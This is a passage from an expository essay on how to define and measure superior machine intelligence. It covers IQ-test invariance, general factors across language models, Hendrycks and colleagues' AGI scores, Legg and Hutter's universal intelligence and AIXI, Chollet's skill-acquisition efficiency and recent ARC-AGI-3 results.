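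Few psychologists think that people became more intelligent by this much. In 2004, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues tested for *measurement invariance*. A test is measurement-invariant if people with the same underlying ability have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. The tests they examined were not invariant across generations. Part of the gain came from changes in how people handled particular subtests rather than from a general rise in ability, perhaps because people had become more used to abstract puzzles. Comparisons between cultures can fail in the same way, since communities differ in which abilities they value and practise.

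### Giving the tests to machines

If an IQ test doesn't measure quite the same thing in people born 30 years apart, it probably doesn't measure the same thing in people and language models. For example, most adults can repeat about five digits backwards, and how many they manage indicates how much they can hold in mind. A simple program can reverse a million digits, but we can't infer anything about its reasoning from that. People who can reverse digits can usually also count the mugs in a picture, whereas a machine can have either ability without the other.

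In 2003, long before language models, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that scored close to the human average on several IQ tests and could do nothing else. In 2011 Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, challenged the builders of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, to have it take an IQ test. Dowe and José Hernández-Orallo replied in 2012 with *IQ Tests Are Not for Machines, Yet*, which cited the earlier program. Human IQ tests can be short because the people who take them already share many abilities, such as seeing, talking and learning from experience, and the tests only have to measure how they differ.

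Today's models are much more general than that program, which weakens the objection. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that, given a good measure of difficulty, humans and AI systems tend to fail on the same questions. For example, both do worse at addition as the numbers get longer. This helps predict where a model will fail. But invariance also requires that a person and a model of equal ability have the same chance of answering a question correctly, and nobody has an independent way to establish that their abilities are equal.

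Machines may also have been trained on the answers. Publishers keep IQ questions secret because someone who has studied them can score highly without the ability the score should indicate. A model's training data can include old tests and discussions of them, and developers can train on close imitations. Evaluators can guard against this by rewording the questions or writing new ones.

#### Is there a g for language models?

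Psychologists can look for positive correlations in AI systems by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Ilić and Gignac (2024) did this for 591 language models and 12 benchmarks. One factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and Krakauer found 90% for 19 models on five. All three figures are higher than the human one.

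However, a mixed group can easily produce a large general factor. If a researcher tests the vocabulary and ball-throwing of children aged four to sixteen, the scores will correlate strongly, because older children are better at both. IQ norms avoid this by comparing people of the same age. Newer language models are mostly larger, with more and better training, and do better at almost everything. Krakauer warns that both this and companies' use of much the same training text inflate the correlations between models' scores.

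He therefore also looked at shorter periods, using four benchmarks. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, one component accounted for 92% of the variation. Among four models from September 2024 onwards, when companies began releasing models that reason at length before answering, one component accounted for 64%. The newer models may differ in two ways, with some better at long searches for a solution and others better at recalling facts. As Krakauer says, four models are far too few to establish this.

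Ilić and Gignac preferred to call their factor "artificial general achievement" rather than intelligence, because the benchmarks mostly reward acquired knowledge and gave little evidence of fluid reasoning. A more basic problem is that a general factor describes how the members of a group differ. A million identical copies of a brilliant model would have no general factor, because their scores would not vary. Krakauer concludes that AI models exhibit general intelligence "in strictly psychometric terms", which is true of the models as a population but doesn't establish whether any one of them is intelligent.

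### Ten abilities and one total

The most ambitious attempt to apply human test theory to AI is by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. Their 33 authors include Kevin McGrew, one of the main developers of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. They count an AI system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They leave out physical abilities, arrange the rest under ten headings and give each heading 10 points out of 100:

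| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total depends on which tasks a system can do, whereas an IQ ranks a person against other people. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, and a grader judges whether a system can do them. To test memory storage, a grader might ask a model to recall a grocery list from earlier in the day. Both models scored zero on storage because they learned nothing lasting from their conversations, and they lost points on retrieval because they often made things up.

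GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 on seven abilities and the same on three, so no choice of weights would put GPT-4 ahead. But GPT-5's total score depends on the weights. On knowledge, literacy, mathematics and reasoning alone, it gets 36 points out of 40, or 90%. On the three kinds of memory plus vision and hearing, it gets 18 out of 50, or 36%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth and acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that the theory fixes the list of abilities, but people must still decide how to adapt the human tests and combine the results.

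Adding the scores up is particularly questionable. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, but in a sum, strong parts make up for weak ones. They recognise that a system that scored 90% but couldn't store memories would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging for the same reason. With a geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together), GPT-5 would get zero. That seems too harsh for a model with full marks in mathematics, but it fits the engine analogy better than the summed score of 57% does.

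The *A Definition of AGI* website still lists scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and some of the gaps have surely narrowed since. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, the ability to work out unstated rules from feedback. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments whose goals the player has to infer, and 99.9% when the testers' software preserved its reasoning between steps. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median human. GPT-6 Astra would probably do much better than GPT-5 on the reasoning part of *A Definition of AGI*, although nobody can convert an ARC-AGI-3 score into a score on that part.

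The main problem with using this scale to define *superior* intelligence is that it stops at 100%. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics in 2025, so no later model could score higher there, however much better it was. Hendrycks and colleagues intended this limit. Their scale is for human-level AI, and they adopt Bostrom's definition for superintelligence.

### Scoring the task instead of the test-taker

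In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate how much each test question demands on 18 scales: eleven for cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, five for fields of knowledge, and two for how unusual and how long the task is. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved without her knowing might get a 4 for modelling other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. They left out working memory and processing speed, which they think reveal little about AI systems. Those two abilities make up a fifth of Hendrycks and colleagues' total.

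Rating thousands of questions by hand would be slow, so Zhou and colleagues wrote detailed instructions and had the language model GPT-4o apply them to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed closely with those of five people. The team then gave the questions to 15 models. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. This is similar to METR's time horizon, which uses hours instead of demand.

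The ability score doesn't depend on how many hard questions the test contains. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If the testers had repeated the hardest questions 500 times, its accuracy would have dropped below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3. Adding a billion better models to the comparison wouldn't change its ability score either, though it would sharply lower an IQ, which is measured relative to other test-takers.

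The profiles also help predict failures. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor on these ratings and tested it on benchmarks not used in its training. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the predictor correctly identified which was which about 75% of the time. A language model that they trained on the questions' wording did so 69% of the time. A profile of this kind supports claims of superiority in individual abilities, but it supports an overall claim only where one agent dominates another.

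People do come back in through the choice of levels. To make a 4 in logic comparable with a 4 in history, Zhou and colleagues used a rule of thumb under which each extra level means that about a tenth as many people could answer. They did not check this against a sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues try to supply the missing norms from international school tests and other human data, using a language model to estimate how the rest of the world would do. On their version of the scale, a question's level is

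L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly and B is the factor by which that share falls with each level. If B is 10, a question that one person in 100 can answer is at level 2, and one that a single person on Earth can answer is at about level 9.9. That is the same rarity as an IQ of 195.

Zhou and colleagues' scales have no upper limit, so raters could in principle extend them by describing harder tasks. But above level 9.9, raters would have no human success rates to check their ratings against, and would have to decide what makes one task harder than another when no person can do either.

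## Can success at many goals in many environments define it?

Comparing tasks that no human can do requires a measure that doesn't refer to people. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) uses the length of computer programs. It starts from the statement that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and defines each part mathematically.

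### From a coin game to a formula

The agent and its environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The idea of a reward comes from animal training, where trainers use treats because they can't explain to a dog what a trick is for. Rewards also suit machines that understand language no better than dogs do. The agent always tries to get as much reward as it can. The environment determines what earns a reward, so changing the environment changes the goal.

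One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game with two coins. In each round a player guesses how many heads will come up (none, one or two) and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins the best strategy is to always guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a more intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

Formally, an agent is any rule that turns the history so far into probabilities for the next action. An environment is any rule that turns the history into probabilities for the next observation and reward. A person pressing buttons counts as an agent, and so does a huge table of stored answers. Legg and Hutter accept the table because they care only about how well an agent performs.

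Legg and Hutter measure performance by V, the total reward that an agent can expect in an environment. Which agent has the higher total can depend on when the count stops. Suppose that one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36. The explorer catches up at round 640 and leads after that. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a cut-off by admitting only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. Each environment then determines how much reward is available at each stage, and V always lies between 0 and 1.

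Legg and Hutter admit every such environment that a computer could simulate, including ones that involve chance. There are infinitely many, so equal weights could not add up to 1, and some environments have to count for more than others. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something on a chosen computer, the *reference machine*. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a very short program can print it. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a high K, because very few such records can be printed by a program much shorter than the record itself.

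An environment μ gets the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit halves the weight. An environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. The universal intelligence Υ of an agent π is the weighted sum over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The weights also reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On an IQ test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, but then gives 58. Someone who answers 58 has made no logical mistake, but has ignored a much simpler pattern. An agent in an unfamiliar environment constantly faces the same kind of choice, and Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that favours agents who expect simple patterns.

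Such bets sometimes fail. In another of their examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each, and the player wins the note by saying "yes". By the thirteenth note any intelligent player says "yes", and the man pulls out a gun and shoots. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might have said "no" and survived. Legg and Hutter still regard "yes" as the intelligent answer. Their measure generally gives less weight to a game with a hidden trap, since it takes a longer program than the same game without one.

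Narrow systems score badly. Deep Blue plays superb chess, but chess is only one environment, and not an especially simple one. Legg and Hutter argue that a crude learner, which only records its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed, would score higher because it finds some regularity in almost every environment.

The emphasis on simple environments may make superior intelligence hard to detect in the scores. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, equivalent to about a dozen typed characters, almost completely determine an agent's score, even though almost all environments are more complex. If proving deep theorems needs more complex environments than these, Riemann's score might differ from an ordinary adult's only after many decimal places. Legg and Hutter did not know how well people would score, but they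 suspected that the human brain, which is specialised for human senses, might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

### AIXI, the highest scorer

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible Υ, which he called AIXI. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, with simpler ones more probable. After each observation it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, which favours the hypotheses that predicted the observation well. It then calculates the average reward each possible course of action would bring across the hypotheses, and takes the first step of the best one. As Genewein and colleagues explain, AIXI has the highest weighted average across environments, but it doesn't beat every rival in every environment.

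No computer can run AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because both depend on K. To find a string's K, one would have to take a program that prints the string and check that no shorter program does. Some of the shorter programs may run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop. A program that is still running might therefore print the string later. Even if K were known, AIXI's planning would take an impossible amount of computation.

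Legg and Hutter compare this with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern that allows a shorter description. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, but the definition is still useful, and statisticians test for the patterns they can think of. Similarly, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) turns the definition of intelligence into a practical test by generating random programs on a simple reference machine and using them as environments.

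### Three agents and three environments

A small example shows how much depends on the weights. Three agents have the following expected rewards in three environments:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Score with weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Score with weights 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Agent B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
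| Agent C | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.855 | 0.795 |

A leads B by 0.71 to 0.62 with the first set of weights, and B leads A by 0.65 to 0.56 with the second. A is 0.3 better in environment 1, B is 0.3 better in environment 2, and they tie in environment 3, so their ranking depends on which of the first two environments has more weight. In Legg and Hutter's scheme, an environment's weight doubles if its program is one bit shorter. A is therefore more intelligent than B if the program for environment 1 is one bit shorter than the program for environment 2, and less intelligent if it is one bit longer.

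C does better than A and B in all three environments, so it dominates them and ranks first however the environments are weighted. Dominance does not rank A against B. Mathematicians call a ranking that can leave some pairs unranked a partial order.

### How the reference machine can reverse the ranking

The length of a program depends on the language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, the program for chess is one word long. Computer scientists often treat this as a minor problem, because any two universal machines give values of K that differ by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of an interpreter that lets one machine run programs written for the other. But K is an exponent in Legg and Hutter's formula, so a fixed difference in K can multiply a weight. A 100-bit interpreter can change some weights by a factor of about a million trillion trillion.

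Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a different reference machine could change the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that it can be almost as large as the scale allows. For any agent whose behaviour a computer can calculate, some reference machine puts its score as close as you like to the highest possible score. Even an agent that does nothing can therefore score as almost maximally intelligent. An AIXI built on one machine can also score almost 0 on another machine, where the best agents score almost 1.

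A short proof shows that AIXI can fail. Suppose that AIXI's first action is to go left, and that in one environment going left first brings a reward of 0 forever, while any other first action brings the maximum reward forever. A new weighting can give this environment 99% of the total weight and share the remaining 1% among all environments in the old proportions. Every computable environment still has some weight, so the new weighting is as universal as the old one. Under the new weighting, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts by going right scores at least 0.99.

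Leike and Hutter give a do-nothing agent a near-maximal intelligence score by using a *dogmatic prior*. This prior puts most of the weight on a world that behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, and gives no reward ever again if it does anything else. An AIXI with these weights also does nothing, because it expects to lose all future reward if it acts, so it never tests whether that would happen. AIXI has the highest possible score under its own weights, and the do-nothing agent behaves almost identically, so it scores almost as high. This works only while AIXI expects at least a little reward from doing nothing. If it expects almost none, it loses almost nothing by acting.

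Bad weights do much less harm to a system that only predicts than to an agent. The predictor sees the correct answer whatever it guessed, so a poor choice of machine causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

These theorems show that bad reference machines exist, but leave open whether sensible ones would give conflicting results. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* reports much the same results after several small changes to its machine, which is encouraging, although it tested only one basic design. It is also hard to say what makes a machine sensible. One proposal is to require a short interpreter in both directions between the new machine and a standard one, but somebody would have to choose the standard machine, and by Leike and Hutter's calculations, a dogmatic machine could come close to passing. If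 the threshold for disobeying is an expected reward of 1%, seven extra bits are enough to run the standard machine's programs on the dogmatic one. The interpreter in the other direction has to describe the favoured behaviour, but "do nothing" has a very short description.

Dominance doesn't solve the problem if every computable environment is included. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent then dominates any other. For any two agents that behave differently, there is an environment that leads both to the point where they first act differently, and from then on gives full reward for one choice and nothing for the other. AIXI therefore does not dominate even the agent that does nothing. C dominates A and B in the table because the table has only three environments.

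### What the no-free-lunch theorems add

Weighting all problems in a finite set equally avoids having to choose weights, but the *no-free-lunch theorems* show that this can leave no guess better than any other. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example in which an unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. The rule turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, so most people would guess that it turns 0 into 0. But about 288 quintillion rules fit these three observations, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer for 0. If all rules count equally, every guess has the same one-in-19 chance of being right.

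David Wolpert proved a well-known theorem of this kind in 1996. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes it as showing that every learning method gets 50% of unseen examples right, on average across all possible yes-or-no classification problems. So if all these problems count equally, no learner is superior to any other.

Some critics have concluded from the theorems that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter correctly reply that the theorems assume all problems have equal weight, while their own definition doesn't. The theorems do show that anyone who ranks learners must favour some problems over others. Past experience alone can't justify that choice. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same counting argument to whole sequences of problems and find that the problems seen so far are compatible with every possible next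 one.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) calls Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because a system with finite energy would have almost none to spend on each of infinitely many tasks. This objection overlooks the definition's weights on environments. Because the weights have a finite total, a finite set of environments accounts for nearly all of the score, and an agent can do well while ignoring the rest. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have argued that human brains are general because they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply, more convincingly, that real brains have little of any of these and can handle only a small fraction of possible problems.

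There is good evidence that simple patterns deserve extra weight in the real world. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) observes that if all possibilities counted equally, a thousand years of blue skies would give no reason to expect a blue sky tomorrow rather than a green one. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data, such as flight delays and ad clicks, into images and gave them to neural networks designed for photographs. The networks still learned to predict well, although the tables had nothing in common with photographs. Very different real problems seem to share some kind of simple structure, which one general learner can exploit.

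This supports a preference for simplicity but doesn't select a language in which to measure it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Ebtekar and colleagues defend it, but they accept that any set of weights amounts to a preference for simplicity in some language. They propose measuring simplicity from an "information vantage point", which includes everything the learner already has access to. For someone who has memorised *Hamlet*, the words "text of Hamlet" are a complete description of the play. This makes good sense for a single learner, but a person and an AI system have different vantage points, so anyone comparing the two would still have to decide whose to use.

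### Is every weighting arbitrary?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that any single scale of intelligence has rivals that are about as plausible. They argue that goals and environments are so numerous and varied that, even before choosing weights, nobody can sort them into types without making arbitrary choices. Chess, for instance, could be one environment, or three if blitz and correspondence chess count separately, and splitting it may triple its influence on the total. A tester who concentrates on tasks that people care about is measuring similarity to humans.

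Legg and Hutter's definition is probably the most serious attempt at a neutral scale, since program length has nothing to do with human tastes. Leike and Hutter's theorem strengthens Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case because even this scale depends on a choice that nobody knows how to make neutrally.

Oldenburg and colleagues describe a more radical objection. A weighted sum requires success in different environments to be comparable, which pluralists about intelligence deny. Desert ants find their way home by tracking how far and in which directions they have walked. This works well on featureless ground but would work badly in a forest, where other animals navigate by landmarks. Pluralists hold that the ants and the forest animals are solving different problems, so it makes no sense to ask which are more intelligent. But if every strategy that works in its own surroundings counts as intelligent,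 the word no longer distinguishes anything, as Oldenburg and colleagues recognise, and "superior intelligence" has no meaning.

One response to the arbitrariness is to give up neutrality and restrict the definition to tasks that matter to people. Genewein and colleagues, whose threshold for superintelligence already refers to domains of human interest, suggest limiting the tasks to those of "current and future human interest". This can restore dominance by excluding the environments in Leike and Hutter's proof, since nobody cares about a world that gives full reward for ever because of one arbitrary move. Keeping only simple environments would not be enough, because the ones in the proof are quite simple. However, Genewein and colleagues warn that a sharp cut-off would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees about AIXI, and it is hard to list the future interests of people who don't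 yet know what they will want.

*Soft weights* avoid the cut-off by giving every computable environment some weight, but more to those that people care about. This is done by choosing a reference machine on which programs for those environments are short. An AIXI built on that machine would still have the highest score, and an unforeseen task would still affect the score. But two people with different interests would choose different weights, and might disagree about whether A or B is more intelligent.

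The best response is to accept a partial order, which can still rank more pairs than dominance alone. People who disagree about exact weights often agree about some comparisons. If everyone accepts that environment 1 matters more than environment 2, then A is more intelligent than B, whether the weights are 0.6 and 0.3 or 0.4 and 0.35. On this approach, one agent is superior to another if it scores higher under every reasonable weighting. Where the ranking depends on which reasonable weighting is used, neither agent is superior overall, and we can only say what each is better at.

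Chilson and Schwitzgebel show that no weighting is uniquely correct, but a ranking that holds under every reasonable weighting isn't arbitrary, which answers much of their objection. People would still argue about which weightings are reasonable and which tasks belong on the list. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense should be one of the easier cases to rank, since only a very odd weighting could rank it second.

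### Efficiency relative to humans

Some writers on AI safety instead ask whether people could improve on what the agent does, a comparison that needs neither weights nor a scale. An agent is *efficient relative to humans* if people can neither foresee an error in its estimates nor find an action that would serve its goals better than the one it chooses.

Suppose a machine estimates the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. Its answer will be slightly wrong, but the machine can still be efficient. If a person can tell in advance that the answer will be about 10% too low, however, the machine has failed to use something a human knew, so it isn't efficient. Similarly, share prices often turn out to have been too high or too low, but very few people can reliably tell which beforehand.

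The same applies to actions. A machine isn't efficient if people can identify, without hindsight, a plan that would better achieve its goals. The player who said "yes" to the thirteenth $10 note made a fatal choice, but nobody with the same information could have recommended "no".

Efficiency works well as a standard for tasks where performance has an upper limit. No machine can beat a careful human at noughts and crosses, because perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw. If superintelligence required beating people at everything, this game alone would make it impossible. A machine that plays noughts and crosses perfectly is still efficient, because no human can suggest a better move.

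A simple table of moves can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so efficiency at one task is weak evidence of intelligence. The test has to cover a wide range of domains, which again raises the question of which ones to include. It also requires knowing the agent's goals, since a chess program that seems to play badly may have losing as its goal. Efficiency doesn't guarantee superiority, because two perfect players are efficient relative to each other. One agent is superior only if it is efficient relative to the other and the other is not efficient relative to it.

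Between two humans, this works fairly well within a narrow field. A beginner who disagrees with a grandmaster's move should nearly always assume that the grandmaster is right, although a tired grandmaster can leave a queen undefended and a beginner can notice.

The definition almost never works for comparing people across all domains. Everyone knows things that cleverer people don't. A toddler, for example, may be the only person in the house who knows where the car keys are. Giving two people the same information would remove that advantage, but people also make mistakes that others can predict. A mathematician who has missed every deadline for ten years may sincerely promise a paper by Friday, and a less talented colleague can correctly predict that it will be late.

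## Do learning speed, time and equipment count?

A stored table of moves could in principle do far more than play noughts and crosses. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation just by looking up its replies. Its programmers write out every sensible conversation up to a certain length. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts the same way as the current one and prints the next line. Its replies are as good as the programmers' own, on any subject. Block thought the machine had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking.

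If Block is right, Legg and Hutter were wrong to judge agents only by how well they perform, and we also need to know how an agent produces its answers.

Nobody could build Block's machine. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, calculates that for conversations of only 100 words, with a vocabulary of 10,000, its lookup table would need 10^400 entries. The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. Anything that converses well on any subject must therefore do more than retrieve answers. Choi proposes that a system memorises if its description has to grow with the number of answers it can give, and knows if a fixed description keeps producing new correct answers. A multiplication table needs 100 entries for the numbers 0 to 9 and 10,000 for the numbers 0 to 99, while the rules of long multiplication fit on one page and work for numbers of any length. This test distinguishes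 the table from the method, but under it a short program for long multiplication counts as knowing multiplication, even though the program can never learn anything else.

### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made learning the central requirement. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. He thought that skill alone was poor evidence, because developers can produce almost any level of it by building in enough rules or supplying enough training examples. His formula therefore divides by what the learner was given. In simplified form, it is the average, over a chosen range of tasks, of

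w × s × D / (P + E)

Here s is the level of skill the learner has to reach, and w is how much the task matters to the person measuring. P stands for priors, the part of the solution the learner had at the start. E stands for experience, the relevant information it received in practice. D is the generalisation difficulty, the part of the solution the learner has to work out because neither the priors nor the practice material supplies it. Chollet expresses P, E and D as fractions of the length of the shortest program that can do the task at the required level.

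Suppose that Ana and Ben learn an unfamiliar card game from the same 20 practice hands, until each can beat a certain opponent half the time. Both start with a fifth of what they need, the hands supply another fifth, and they have to work out the rest. Ana gets there after playing the hands once. Ben forgets so much that he has to play them five times, and receives the same information afresh each time. Cara also plays them once, but she already knows a similar game. A fourth player is a program that comes with the complete strategy. If w and s are both 1, their scores are:

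| | P | E | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Cara | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Program with the complete strategy | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four now play equally well. Ana scores three times as high as Ben because she needed less practice, and higher than Cara because she started with less. The program scores zero, the same result Block wanted for his table.

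The formula relies on the length of the shortest program, so it has the same problems as Legg and Hutter's. Nobody knows how to measure what fraction of a card game someone already knows. The formula also leaves out the time, computation and energy that learning takes, though Chollet mentioned them as possible additions.

### The ARC tests

Chollet's practical test, now called ARC-AGI, is designed to equalise priors instead of measuring them. Its puzzles require only what nearly everyone learns in early childhood, such as counting and the idea that objects persist. In the first two versions, each puzzle gives a few examples, each showing a coloured grid before and after a change. The test-taker must infer the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid.

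People find most of these puzzles manageable. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who took the private version of the first test scored 97% and 98%. Between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle in the second test, and at least two of them solved it. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the second test's private puzzles, at a computing cost of $0.20 each. According to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*, the winner a year later, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85%.

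ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, is closer to Chollet's definition because it records how much practice a player needs. It consists of 135 small games without instructions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the score for each completed level as

(human actions / AI actions)²

On ARC-AGI-3, a model that takes 20 actions where the human standard is 10 scores 25%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between them. A model that takes 5 actions would score 400%, but ARC-AGI-3 caps each level at 115% and the total at 100%. So, like an IQ test, it can show that an agent passes the human standard but not by how much.

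That standard is also higher than it sounds, because the human figure for each level is roughly the median among first-time players who completed it, which leaves out people who got stuck. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes trials with 458 people and calls every game solvable by humans because at least two people beat each one. But in the 25 games with public results, only 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. All ten players who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another.

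AI systems improved quickly on these games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the best verified score at 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. By early December, Claude Fable 5.2 led under the standard conditions with 81.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% under those conditions and 100% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves.

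The cost of attempting ARC-AGI-3 varies widely. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists about $26,000 for the run that scored 62.7% and $19,000 for the run that scored 99.9% with preserved reasoning. Under the standard conditions, Astra cost more when it thought less. Its medium-effort run scored 38.6% and cost $48,000 because it made more moves, each of which required another call to the model. On the 25 public games, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent that scored 99.0% for $400, or $16 a game. The people in the trials received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved.

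Astra needed 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the human solvers, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. It therefore learns this kind of game from less experience than a typical successful person. Whether it is more intelligent by Chollet's definition also depends on its priors. Astra turned the games into logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them, a skill that presumably comes from a huge amount of training on text and code. If that training supplied much of the solution, P should be high and the score lower. People also bring years of experience with games and puzzles, so it isn't clear which side has the advantage. ARC Prize doesn't regard a perfect score as proof of AGI, because the games are closed and predictable, unlike the real world.

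### Adaptable instead of general

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, agree with Chollet that learning matters more than existing skills. They object to calling such learning "general" and to using human performance as the standard. Their proposed goal is *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how fast it acquires new skills, because testing skills one by one would never end.

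Goldfeder and colleagues argue that human intelligence is not general. Evolution made people good at seeing, walking and other tasks that helped them survive, and people mistake these for the whole range of possible tasks. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, loses to programs that are not particularly hard to write. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards.

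The chess example is weaker than it looks, because it concerns how well people do a task rather than how many tasks they can learn. Someone who speaks twelve languages badly still has a wide range. But the conclusion is probably right, since there are many tasks a person could never do well even with practice, such as echolocating like a bat. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that, with limited resources, a system that only folds proteins should do it better than one that also folds laundry. If so, a machine that surpassed people in virtually all domains might have to be a collection of specialists, or a learner that could specialize for each task.

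Speed of learning is an incomplete measure, however. Unless the measure accounts for priors, as Chollet's does, a system that has most of a skill built in looks like a fast learner. "Fast" could also mean few hours or few examples, and an agent can be fast in one sense and slow in the other. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to decide which tasks are useful, so two people could accept their definition and still disagree about whether a given system meets it.

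### Speed and quality

Thinking speed is different from learning speed. In his 2014 book, Bostrom distinguished *speed superintelligence*, which can do everything a human intellect can do but much faster, from *quality superintelligence*, which is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. He had already separated the two in 2009, when he wrote that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one, but that better architectures and learning algorithms might matter even more. At a million times human speed, a year's thinking would take about 32 seconds.

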